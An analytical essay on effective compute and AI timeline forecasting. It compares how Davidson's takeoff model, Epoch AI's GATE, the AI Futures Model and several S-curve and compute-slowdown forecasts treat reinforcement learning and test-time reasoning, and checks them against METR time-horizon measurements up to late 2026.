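A capability index measures what existing models have achieved. To forecast when AI will reach a new milestone, researchers also need a quantity they can project into the future. Many use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. This lets them keep assuming that more training compute brings more capability, and count RL and longer reasoning as gains in training efficiency.

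### Measuring a method by the training it replaces

Epoch AI explains effective compute with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If the new method needs five times less compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves as much as a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method, so its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

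*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to improvements made after pretraining. It measures the performance p of a model trained with compute C, then its performance p* with the new method added. It then estimates C′, the training compute needed to reach p* without the method. The ratio C′/C is the method's compute-equivalent gain.

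Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results rather than running experiments. One team had used a program to choose among a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Training this program to judge every step, instead of only the final answer, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. When the program judged only final answers, a model with 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about eight.

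Most of the methods in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. But they could greatly increase the compute needed for each answer. Making 100 attempts at each mathematics problem and choosing one was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

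A method has a single compute-equivalent gain only if it shifts the whole curve of performance against compute by the same factor. Suppose that old and new methods both score 20 points at 10²² FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute then adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one. At 10²⁴ FLOP the scores are 40 and 50. The old method would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 50, so the gain is tenfold. At 10²⁶ FLOP it is a hundredfold. The gain also differs if it is defined as the compute saved by the new method. The new method needs only 4.6 times less compute to match the 40 points that the old method scores at 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid and avoid extrapolating their figures to larger models, which forecasters have to do.

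### Nine times GPT-4o

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, uses the same method to estimate o1's compute gain over GPT-4o. It fits an S-curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The curve reaches o1's score at its high reasoning setting at about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. If GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, a GPT model without reasoning would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match o1.

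The result depends heavily on how steep the fitted curve is. On the simplest kind of S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed number. If that number is three and reasoning raises a model's score from 50 to 75 percent, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase only doubled the odds, the same improvement would be worth a 38-fold increase. A large multiplier can therefore mean either that the new method is very good or that more pretraining does little for that test.

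Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a forecaster would count a ninefold gain as about 19 months of progress arriving at once. OpenAI probably achieved the gain with less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o used.

Estimates for other pairs of models range from no gain to about a hundredfold gain, with 10 as a central figure. For one of these pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. Since the two parts multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain gives each a factor of about 3.2. But the multiplier does not account for the extra tokens Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with extended thinking, roughly 20 to 60 times as many as its predecessor.

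Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably overstates how much compute alone improves scores. It would then understate the compute needed to match o1's score, and so the gain from reasoning. The estimates also depend on which base model is paired with each reasoning model, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

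### Davidson's takeoff model

Earlier in 2023, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had built a whole forecast around effective compute. It extends the biological anchors model and asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. His best guess is that the first level requires 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods and the second 10³⁶, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Three factors determine how fast developers cross it:

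effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. If human investment alone drove progress, Davidson expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would close the gap in eight years. AI that does part of the research shortens this to five years with his best-guess settings, and to about three in the median of many simulations with varied settings. The median date for full automation is 2043 in his report and 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* that accompanies the software.

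This model has no separate variable for RL, because Davidson represents every algorithmic improvement as higher software efficiency. A forecaster could include o1 by multiplying that efficiency by nine. This would cover almost one of the four orders of magnitude and, at half an order of magnitude a year, bring the end point forward by nearly two years, assuming that reasoning adds to the software progress already in the model. The model does track the compute available for running AI, and very large amounts of it can bring full automation sooner.

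The assumed rate of software progress turned out to matter more than any single method. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, about 1.3-fold growth a year, and called this conservative. Epoch AI's later best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. This range rests partly on judgement because developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms.

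### GATE's separate term for test-time compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, also measures AI development in effective compute but represents test-time compute explicitly. If C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, and developers can multiply the compute used for an answer by up to ι, the system is as capable as one trained with

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

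Here m is the number of orders of magnitude of test-time compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute, and it is about 1 to 2. If m is 2, a system trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times as much test-time compute performs like one trained with 10³¹ FLOP. Ord's exponent of 1.5 is in the middle of this range, though both figures appear to draw on the same 2023 Epoch AI research. A coding example in Davidson and colleagues' survey also fits the range. Making 1,000 times as many attempts was worth more than 100 times the training compute, which implies an m below 1.5.

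In GATE, the share of work that AI can automate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of C, once C passes a threshold. If the distance from the threshold to full automation is four orders of magnitude, as in Davidson's best guess, the tenfold gain in this example automates a further quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. But these tasks are expensive to automate. If a task needs C_i of training compute to run at its minimum cost, the model multiplies that cost by

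(C_i/C_T)^m

whenever C_i is larger than C_T. A task that needs ten times more training than any model has had therefore costs a hundred times the minimum when m = 2. A larger training run later removes the surcharge. GATE also limits ι, because most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude between training and use. Tasks beyond the limit remain impossible until someone trains a larger model.

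GATE has no separate term for RL. It counts compute spent on RL like any other training compute, so an unusually productive use of it would have to appear as higher software efficiency. But higher software efficiency in GATE increases effective compute for running AI as well as for training it. Entering o1 as a ninefold improvement would therefore allow nine times as many AI workers to run on the same chips, even though reasoning models use more compute per answer. Davidson's model has the same problem. In GATE, a forecaster can avoid it by putting the part of the gain that comes from longer reasoning into ι and only the rest into software efficiency.

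### The AI Futures Model

Both models estimate the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, instead uses measurements of what AI can do. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. The group extrapolates METR's time horizons for coding tasks to the length it thinks an automated coder would need, and uses the result to set the effective compute required.

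As a simplified example of the conversion, suppose that a model can complete tasks that take people one hour with 80 percent reliability, and that an automated coder must do the same for tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The model's time horizon then has to double 11 times, which takes about five years at 5.5 months per doubling. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by six orders of magnitude in five years, so that is the increase an automated coder would require. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead, the required increase would be a little over four orders of magnitude.

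Converting new methods into effective compute changes the forecast date because the authors expect the growth rate of effective compute to change. If the rate stayed constant, extending the time-horizon trend in a straight line would give the same date. Shortages of chips, investment or energy could slow growth, while AI that helps with research could speed it up. The authors also expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. After the automated coder arrives, the model simulates how AI acquires the judgement to choose research directions and then how quickly it improves itself.

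This approach doesn't require an estimate of how much effective compute o1 was worth. Time horizons have grown quickly since 2024 partly because of RL and longer reasoning, so the doubling time already reflects both. But the approach assumes that future effective compute, whatever mix of methods it comes from, will lengthen the horizon as efficiently as the recent mix did.

The December model predicted later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. Its median for a slightly stronger milestone, a superhuman coder, was 2032, up from 2027 or 2028. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, rather than from new evidence about AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author, got a median of late 2030 with his own settings, then added about a year and a half for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 80 percent interval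 ran from 2027 to 2085.

Within months the authors moved their dates forward again. These are the changes that Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| | December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon doubling time, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Time-horizon doubling time, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
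| Median date for an automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Median date for an automated coder, Lifland | 2032 | Mid-2030 |

METR had released a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued it. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. In the simplified example, this change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months saves more than 16 months over the remaining 11 doublings, so the forecast is more sensitive to the recent trend than to the end point.

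### Coding speed and revenue

By August 2026, the authors thought that relying on time horizons alone had serious weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Small disagreements about how the doublings will speed up also produce very different dates. The authors therefore added two other ways to set the effective compute required.

Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of about May 2028.

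The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, and the doubling time estimated from such surveys is roughly 3.5 months, after a correction for an unusually strong model. At these values, the automated coder would arrive within ten months. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, with doublings every five months, the automated coder would take almost four years. The full model is more complicated. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, fits the curve to the present uplift and its doubling time, and uses it to estimate when the engineers will no longer be needed.

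The other new method extrapolates the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the method relies on a guess about how much revenue a company would have on first achieving an automated coder. Unlike a benchmark score, revenue reflects what customers will pay for. But it can also grow without any improvement in the underlying model, because it rises when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers or when each job uses more tokens.

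To connect these methods, the authors treat the ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute. They set the current level at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then

ECI = 161 + (15/g) × log₁₀(E/E_now)

where E is effective compute and E_now is its level in August 2026. With Redwood Research's fifteenfold growth, g is about 1.18 and each order of magnitude adds nearly 13 points.

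By this conversion, Epoch AI's estimated ninefold gain should be worth about 12 points on the index, and o1 scored 13.3 points more than GPT-4o. This close match is only weak support for the estimate, because the growth rates used in the conversion come from different years and apply to more than one company. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, which corresponds to a gain of only 3.3 times on the same scale. The assumed growth of 15 points a year also already looks too slow. It implies about 165 points by mid-November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 had 174, although Epoch AI's refitting of the index may explain part of the difference.

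The authors also made the ECI the default display on the model's website instead of effective compute. They pointed out that effective compute cannot be defined without some measure of capability, because researchers need one to decide when two training methods have done equally well. They added that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

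The new methods changed the forecasts little. The three approaches gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, and the forecasters' timelines became slightly shorter overall. With a third forecaster's settings, the model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but the forecaster lowered this to 60 percent because the model seemed overconfident. The agreement between the three approaches is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs to each approach. All the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

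In August the group estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its own *AI 2027* scenario, up from about 65 percent in the first quarter. At 75 percent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### One multiplier for many tasks

A single figure for effective compute hides large differences between tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning and RL from human feedback improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold, but gave no gain on many language tests. The gains from reasoning also vary. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking, the gain was four times as large on a practice version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it could check. The ninefold figure for o1 therefore applies only to GPQA Diamond,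 and forecasts for other kinds of work need different figures.

Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's performance by roughly one standard deviation among human professionals, though such estimates can depend heavily on the choice of tests. Part of its evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams. Scores on AIME and in programming contests also rose by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. The step from o1 to o3 took a tenfold increase in RL compute, and Redwood Research thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 probably did too.

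This treats a tenfold increase in RL as a tenfold increase in effective compute. By Ord's rates, it would equal only about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining, and two such steps would equal a factor of 4.6 instead of 100. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. RL works best on mathematics and programming contests, and a standard deviation on those tasks may be a poor guide to other professions.

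Forecasters can reduce the problem by measuring the kind of work they want to predict. The AI Futures Model uses coding tasks to forecast automated coding, so a multiplier inflated by RL's strength in coding does not distort that forecast. The problem returns when the model forecasts AI that matches top experts in nearly all cognitive work. The AI Futures Model describes its translation from AI research skills to general abilities as very rough.

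### Results that more pretraining never reaches

For some tasks, C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agent programs, which let a language model run code, store notes or browse the web, because no language model of any size could do the same tasks alone. They call the measure "not meaningful" in such cases. Where the old curve is very flat, the estimated gain can be unrealistically large. One estimate in the survey puts the gain from extra training on scientific text, combined with majority voting, at 1.2 million on competition mathematics, which Davidson and colleagues find implausible.

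Even a finite multiplier may describe a training run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and that filling the gap with model-generated text would probably change how performance scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and places RL with checkable rewards among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

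One way round this is to compare each method with its immediate predecessor on tasks that both can do. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs with each other instead of comparing an agent with a bare model. Multiplying the ratios from a series of these comparisons can link methods that are too different to compare directly. The resulting estimate of effective compute is still useful for describing a trend, but it no longer means that a 2020 method with that much compute would do equally well.

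The ratios in such a series also depend on the scale at which researchers measure them. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be the growing advantage of a few methods as developers use more compute. If RL behaves similarly, its multiplier will keep rising as base models improve, but only while developers keep enlarging their training runs.

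GATE acknowledges a related weakness. Its single measure cannot distinguish improvements that achieve existing abilities with less compute from those that make new abilities possible, so automation could arrive earlier or later than the model predicts. GATE keeps the single measure because researchers don't understand the relationship between the two kinds of progress well enough to model them separately.

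### Costs that return with every answer

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Model, a commenter argued that, because longer reasoning costs money at every use, AI might be able to replace programmers in 2031 but remain too expensive to do so until 2035. Lifland replied that the definition of an automated coder includes a limit on cost, so in this scenario the milestone would arrive in 2035. The AI available in 2031 would be too expensive to meet the definition.

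This clarifies what the forecast means, but cost still affects the data behind it. If each record time horizon uses more test-time compute than the last, the trend shows how fast AI improves when spending is not limited, and a forecast of an affordable automated coder should use a slower trend. Lifland accepts the principle and said he would lengthen the doubling time if he thought longer reasoning explained much of the recent progress. But he thinks a large majority of the relevant gains came from other sources, and that abilities become cheaper very quickly once a model has them. Ord's estimates for mathematics and science tests suggest that longer reasoning mattered more than Lifland thinks, though they are better evidence of how much the gains cost than of what caused them.

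Coding uplift reflects these costs better than time horizons do, since engineers waiting for a slow model gain less from it. GATE includes the costs directly through its surcharge on hard tasks, so it can represent the commenter's scenario, in which AI first performs a task at great expense and more training later makes it cheap.

### Gains from a small base

The same commenter suggested that the recent acceleration might be temporary, because developers were rapidly scaling up methods they had spent very little on. Epoch AI made a similar point about RL in 2025. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would reach the scale of their total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. If "every few months" means every four months, growth would fall from three orders of magnitude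 a year to 0.6.

A multiplier estimated during the rapid phase would then be unreliable for predicting later years. Davidson and colleagues had already suggested that some improvements, such as majority voting, may be "one time gains" because there is no obviously better way to do the same thing. They expected other improvements, including better training data and agent programs, to continue, and thought that larger models would make new ones possible. Effective compute combines both kinds in one total, so a forecaster who extrapolates that total assumes that new methods will keep replacing those that stop producing gains.

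Lifland answers that his estimate of the doubling time already allows for a slowdown. In December 2025 he used 5.5 months, about a month longer than METR's 2025 trend of 4.4 months. Over 11 doublings, the extra month or so would delay an automated coder by about a year.

A few months later he shortened his estimate to 4.5 months, mostly because the fast trend had continued. That left almost no allowance relative to the 2025 trend, although METR's revised measurements show a faster trend and so leave somewhat more. Continued fast growth is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but the commenter's explanation also predicts fast growth until RL compute catches up with the rest of training. To test that explanation, forecasters would need to know how much RL compute developers now use, and a model that combines every method into effective compute has no input for that number.

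## Forecasts that treat reasoning as a separate source of progress

Some forecasters treat reasoning as a separate source of AI progress and ask when its gains will run out. If RL and longer reasoning brought a burst of progress that is nearly over, a trend fitted to the past two years will overestimate future progress. Most of these forecasts date from 2025 or early 2026, so some can now be checked against results.

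### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write a model's time horizon h as a product:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is base capability (from pretraining and ordinary post-training) and r is the quality of the model's reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model that doesn't use trained reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. Both b and r follow S-curves over time:

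b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂) and r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

where σ is the same function as in the ECI formula, and the other constants set when each curve rises and how steeply. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first. At its turning point it has reached half its final height, and from then on it adds less each month.

Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the turning point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models began to level off soon after o1-preview appeared, but better reasoning hid the slowdown. The fit also implies that horizons will then level off too, unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

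Ge and colleagues concede that multiplying the two parts is an assumption that needs testing. ECI scores mildly support it. A gain of 5 points on the index corresponds roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so multiplying every horizon by the same factor would add the same number of points to every score. Reasoning did add similar numbers of points in the three pairs of open-weight models that share a base.

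### Why staggered S-curves can look exponential

Suppose that improvements in base capability double the horizon every seven months, from 1 minute to 32 minutes, and then stop. Reasoning adds nothing until then, but afterwards it doubles the horizon every seven months until it has also multiplied it by 32. The horizon reaches about 17 hours after almost six years, with the same doubling time throughout. The points form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a forecaster can't tell from them that the second source of progress is about to run out.

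Ge and colleagues prove a related result for k S-curves with evenly spaced turning points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time and the spacing α is at least 2. Well before the first turning point, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

which means that its growth rate is about k − x/α, the number of S-curves that have yet to turn. After the last turning point, f can't grow by more than a factor of four.

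In this simplified version, every S-curve contributes from the start, so overall growth can only slow down. But METR measured faster growth in horizons in 2025 than in 2024. The full formula can produce a speedup because the bracket contains a 1, so reasoning adds little until γ₂ × r is large compared with 1. The theorem explains why growth would end, but the late start of reasoning has to explain why it stayed steady for so long.

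### A fit to fifteen models

Eight of the 15 models have no trained reasoning. The last of these, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out on 22 October 2024, a month before the fitted turning point for base capability. From that turning point on, the data show only the product of base capability and reasoning, so the split between the two depends on the curve shapes that Ge and colleagues assumed. A steeper rise in base capability and a slower rise in reasoning could fit the later models about as well.

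They compared several curves by the average squared error in the horizon. Taking square roots turns these figures into typical errors in minutes:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve for the whole horizon | 5 minutes |
| Two-part formula with S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part formula with flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Two-part formula with exponentials | 54 minutes |

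Measuring squared error in raw minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 50 percent error on GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes adds 4 to the sum of squares, while a 10 percent error on GPT-5's horizon of about 137 minutes adds 188. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where equal percentage errors count equally, so a comparison in raw minutes puts its curve at a disadvantage.

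The single S-curve has the opposite advantage, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. They instead fitted the two-part formula to the models' success rates on individual tasks. All the errors are in-sample, meaning they used the same 15 models for fitting and testing. The two-part formula also has more adjustable constants than METR's line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They say their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

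METR had already rejected S-curves for the opposite reason. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. The only S-curve in the table has its turning point, where an S-curve reaches half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so this curve implies that horizons will never get much beyond four and a half hours.

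### Running out of room for RL

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would catch up with total training compute within about a year and then grow only about fourfold a year.

The timing follows from Epoch AI's estimates. R1's RL training used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, a gap of at least 2.2 orders of magnitude. If RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months while total training compute grows fourfold a year, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude would close in 8 to 15 months, between January and August 2026.

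Josh You was less sure how this would affect capabilities. Progress "may" slow, he wrote, and could stall earlier if developers run out of suitable problems to train on. It could also stay fast if better data and algorithms, rather than compute, have caused most of the gains so far.

Five months later, Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?* He illustrated his millionfold increase in RL with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. xAI would have to replace each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs and use five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that cheap RL scaling was nearly over, leaving longer reasoning as the remaining way to turn more compute into better results. He gave no date for any milestone, but a forecaster who accepts his argument should expect less from each further increase in compute, and therefore longer timelines.

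### A slowdown in all research compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much longer. They assume that the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve A by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The constant β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If developers also keep the split between training and experiments constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute.

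OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this slowdown delays the first AI that completes one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029, the date on the old trend, to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

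The model combines pretraining and RL in C and leaves out test-time compute. It can show what happens if research budgets grow more slowly, but not if developers spend a growing budget on a method with poorer returns, which is Ord's concern.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues plotted estimated horizons against training compute for models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Lines with one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each group of results. The figure rose to 95 percent when they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same pretraining loss under the Chinchilla law, so loss predicted the time horizon slightly better than compute did for these older models. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the check does not test whether the slope still holds after heavy RL.

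### What METR could measure in 2026

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks. METR (2026) combined the new results with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and found the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

The next models were well ahead of that trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her median at 24 hours to allow for faster progress. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too low.

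The 12-hour figure has a wide 95 percent interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In October, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models and 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to check how far the chart depends on METR's method. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curve and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

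This affects models from the GPT-4 period most. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success rates. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could rise faster or slower with task length beyond the suite's current maximum of about 30 hours. A further doubling of the horizon would then represent a different gain in ability.

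The blogger ErnestScribbler tested another weak point, the human completion times, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). Allowing for failed attempts and rough estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If stronger testers did the harder tasks, that could still have distorted the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

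METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

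### Which forecasts have failed

The single S-curve has failed, because Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the curve's ceiling before Ge and colleagues published, and even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is above it. The new task suite may have shifted the horizons somewhat, but a general error in the human times would not explain the failure, since it would also have shifted the earlier results that set the ceiling.

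The two-part formula is harder to score. Its predictions stay close to METR's old trend until about 3 July 2026 and level off afterwards. The old trend grows by a factor of only about 1.7 between July and early December, while the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 12, so a modest slowdown since July would not be detectable in the measured horizons.

A large overshoot would still be evidence against the forecast. In the forecast, base capability and reasoning can each at most double after 6 June 2026, so the horizon can never reach four times its value on that date. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every 196 days gives a horizon of about 6.7 hours in early June, and therefore a limit of about 27 hours. Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score is 24 points above GPT-5's, which implies a horizon of more than 60 hours at 5 points per doubling. This conversion is rough, and nobody knows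 whether it holds for horizons this long, but it suggests that the fitted dates were too early.

You's forecast about compute remains unconfirmed because leading developers don't publish their RL compute. xAI may have been using as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025, while Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not quite there. The slowdown that You thought possible has not appeared in the ECI or, as far as METR can measure, in time horizons. Ord's forecast was wrong if it meant that overall progress should have slowed by now. His narrower claim, that further RL compute brings poor returns, is untested because no developer has published a new curve of scores against RL compute at a comparable scale.

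The delays that Whitfill and colleagues forecast cannot be tested until compute growth slows. But they started from the assumption that the horizon would keep growing at its steady rate until then, which already looks doubtful because the horizon has grown faster.

Forecasters have also erred by expecting too much from RL. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that greatly scaled-up RL would bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon just over a quarter as long.

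### A wrong date or a wrong mechanism

Continued progress refutes a predicted date more easily than the mechanism behind it. Ge and colleagues allow for new breakthroughs, so defenders of the theory could explain any further growth by adding a third S-curve. To make the theory testable, they have to specify in advance what would count as a new source of progress, or predict something about the sources already included.

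The forecast predicts that base capability can at most double after November 2024, and the evidence so far is against this. Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model from July 2025, scored 10.6 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the same rough conversion, that implies a horizon four times as long, and even the bottom of K2's interval implies one almost three times as long. Some of K2's gain may have come from RL, which would make the base and reasoning parts of the forecast harder to separate. But if base models are still improving, the fit attributes too much of the recent growth to reasoning.

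Faster, AI-assisted research may also be hiding a real slowdown in the returns to RL. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports results from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. If so, better algorithms could be making up for weaker returns from compute, and progress could continue even if You and Ord are right about RL. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

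The same finding is a more direct problem for Whitfill and colleagues, whose main model assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms. When they included researchers' labour as well, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. That version assumes that labour grows at the same rate as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year. AI that does research could make labour grow much faster, and a compute slowdown would then cause shorter delays.

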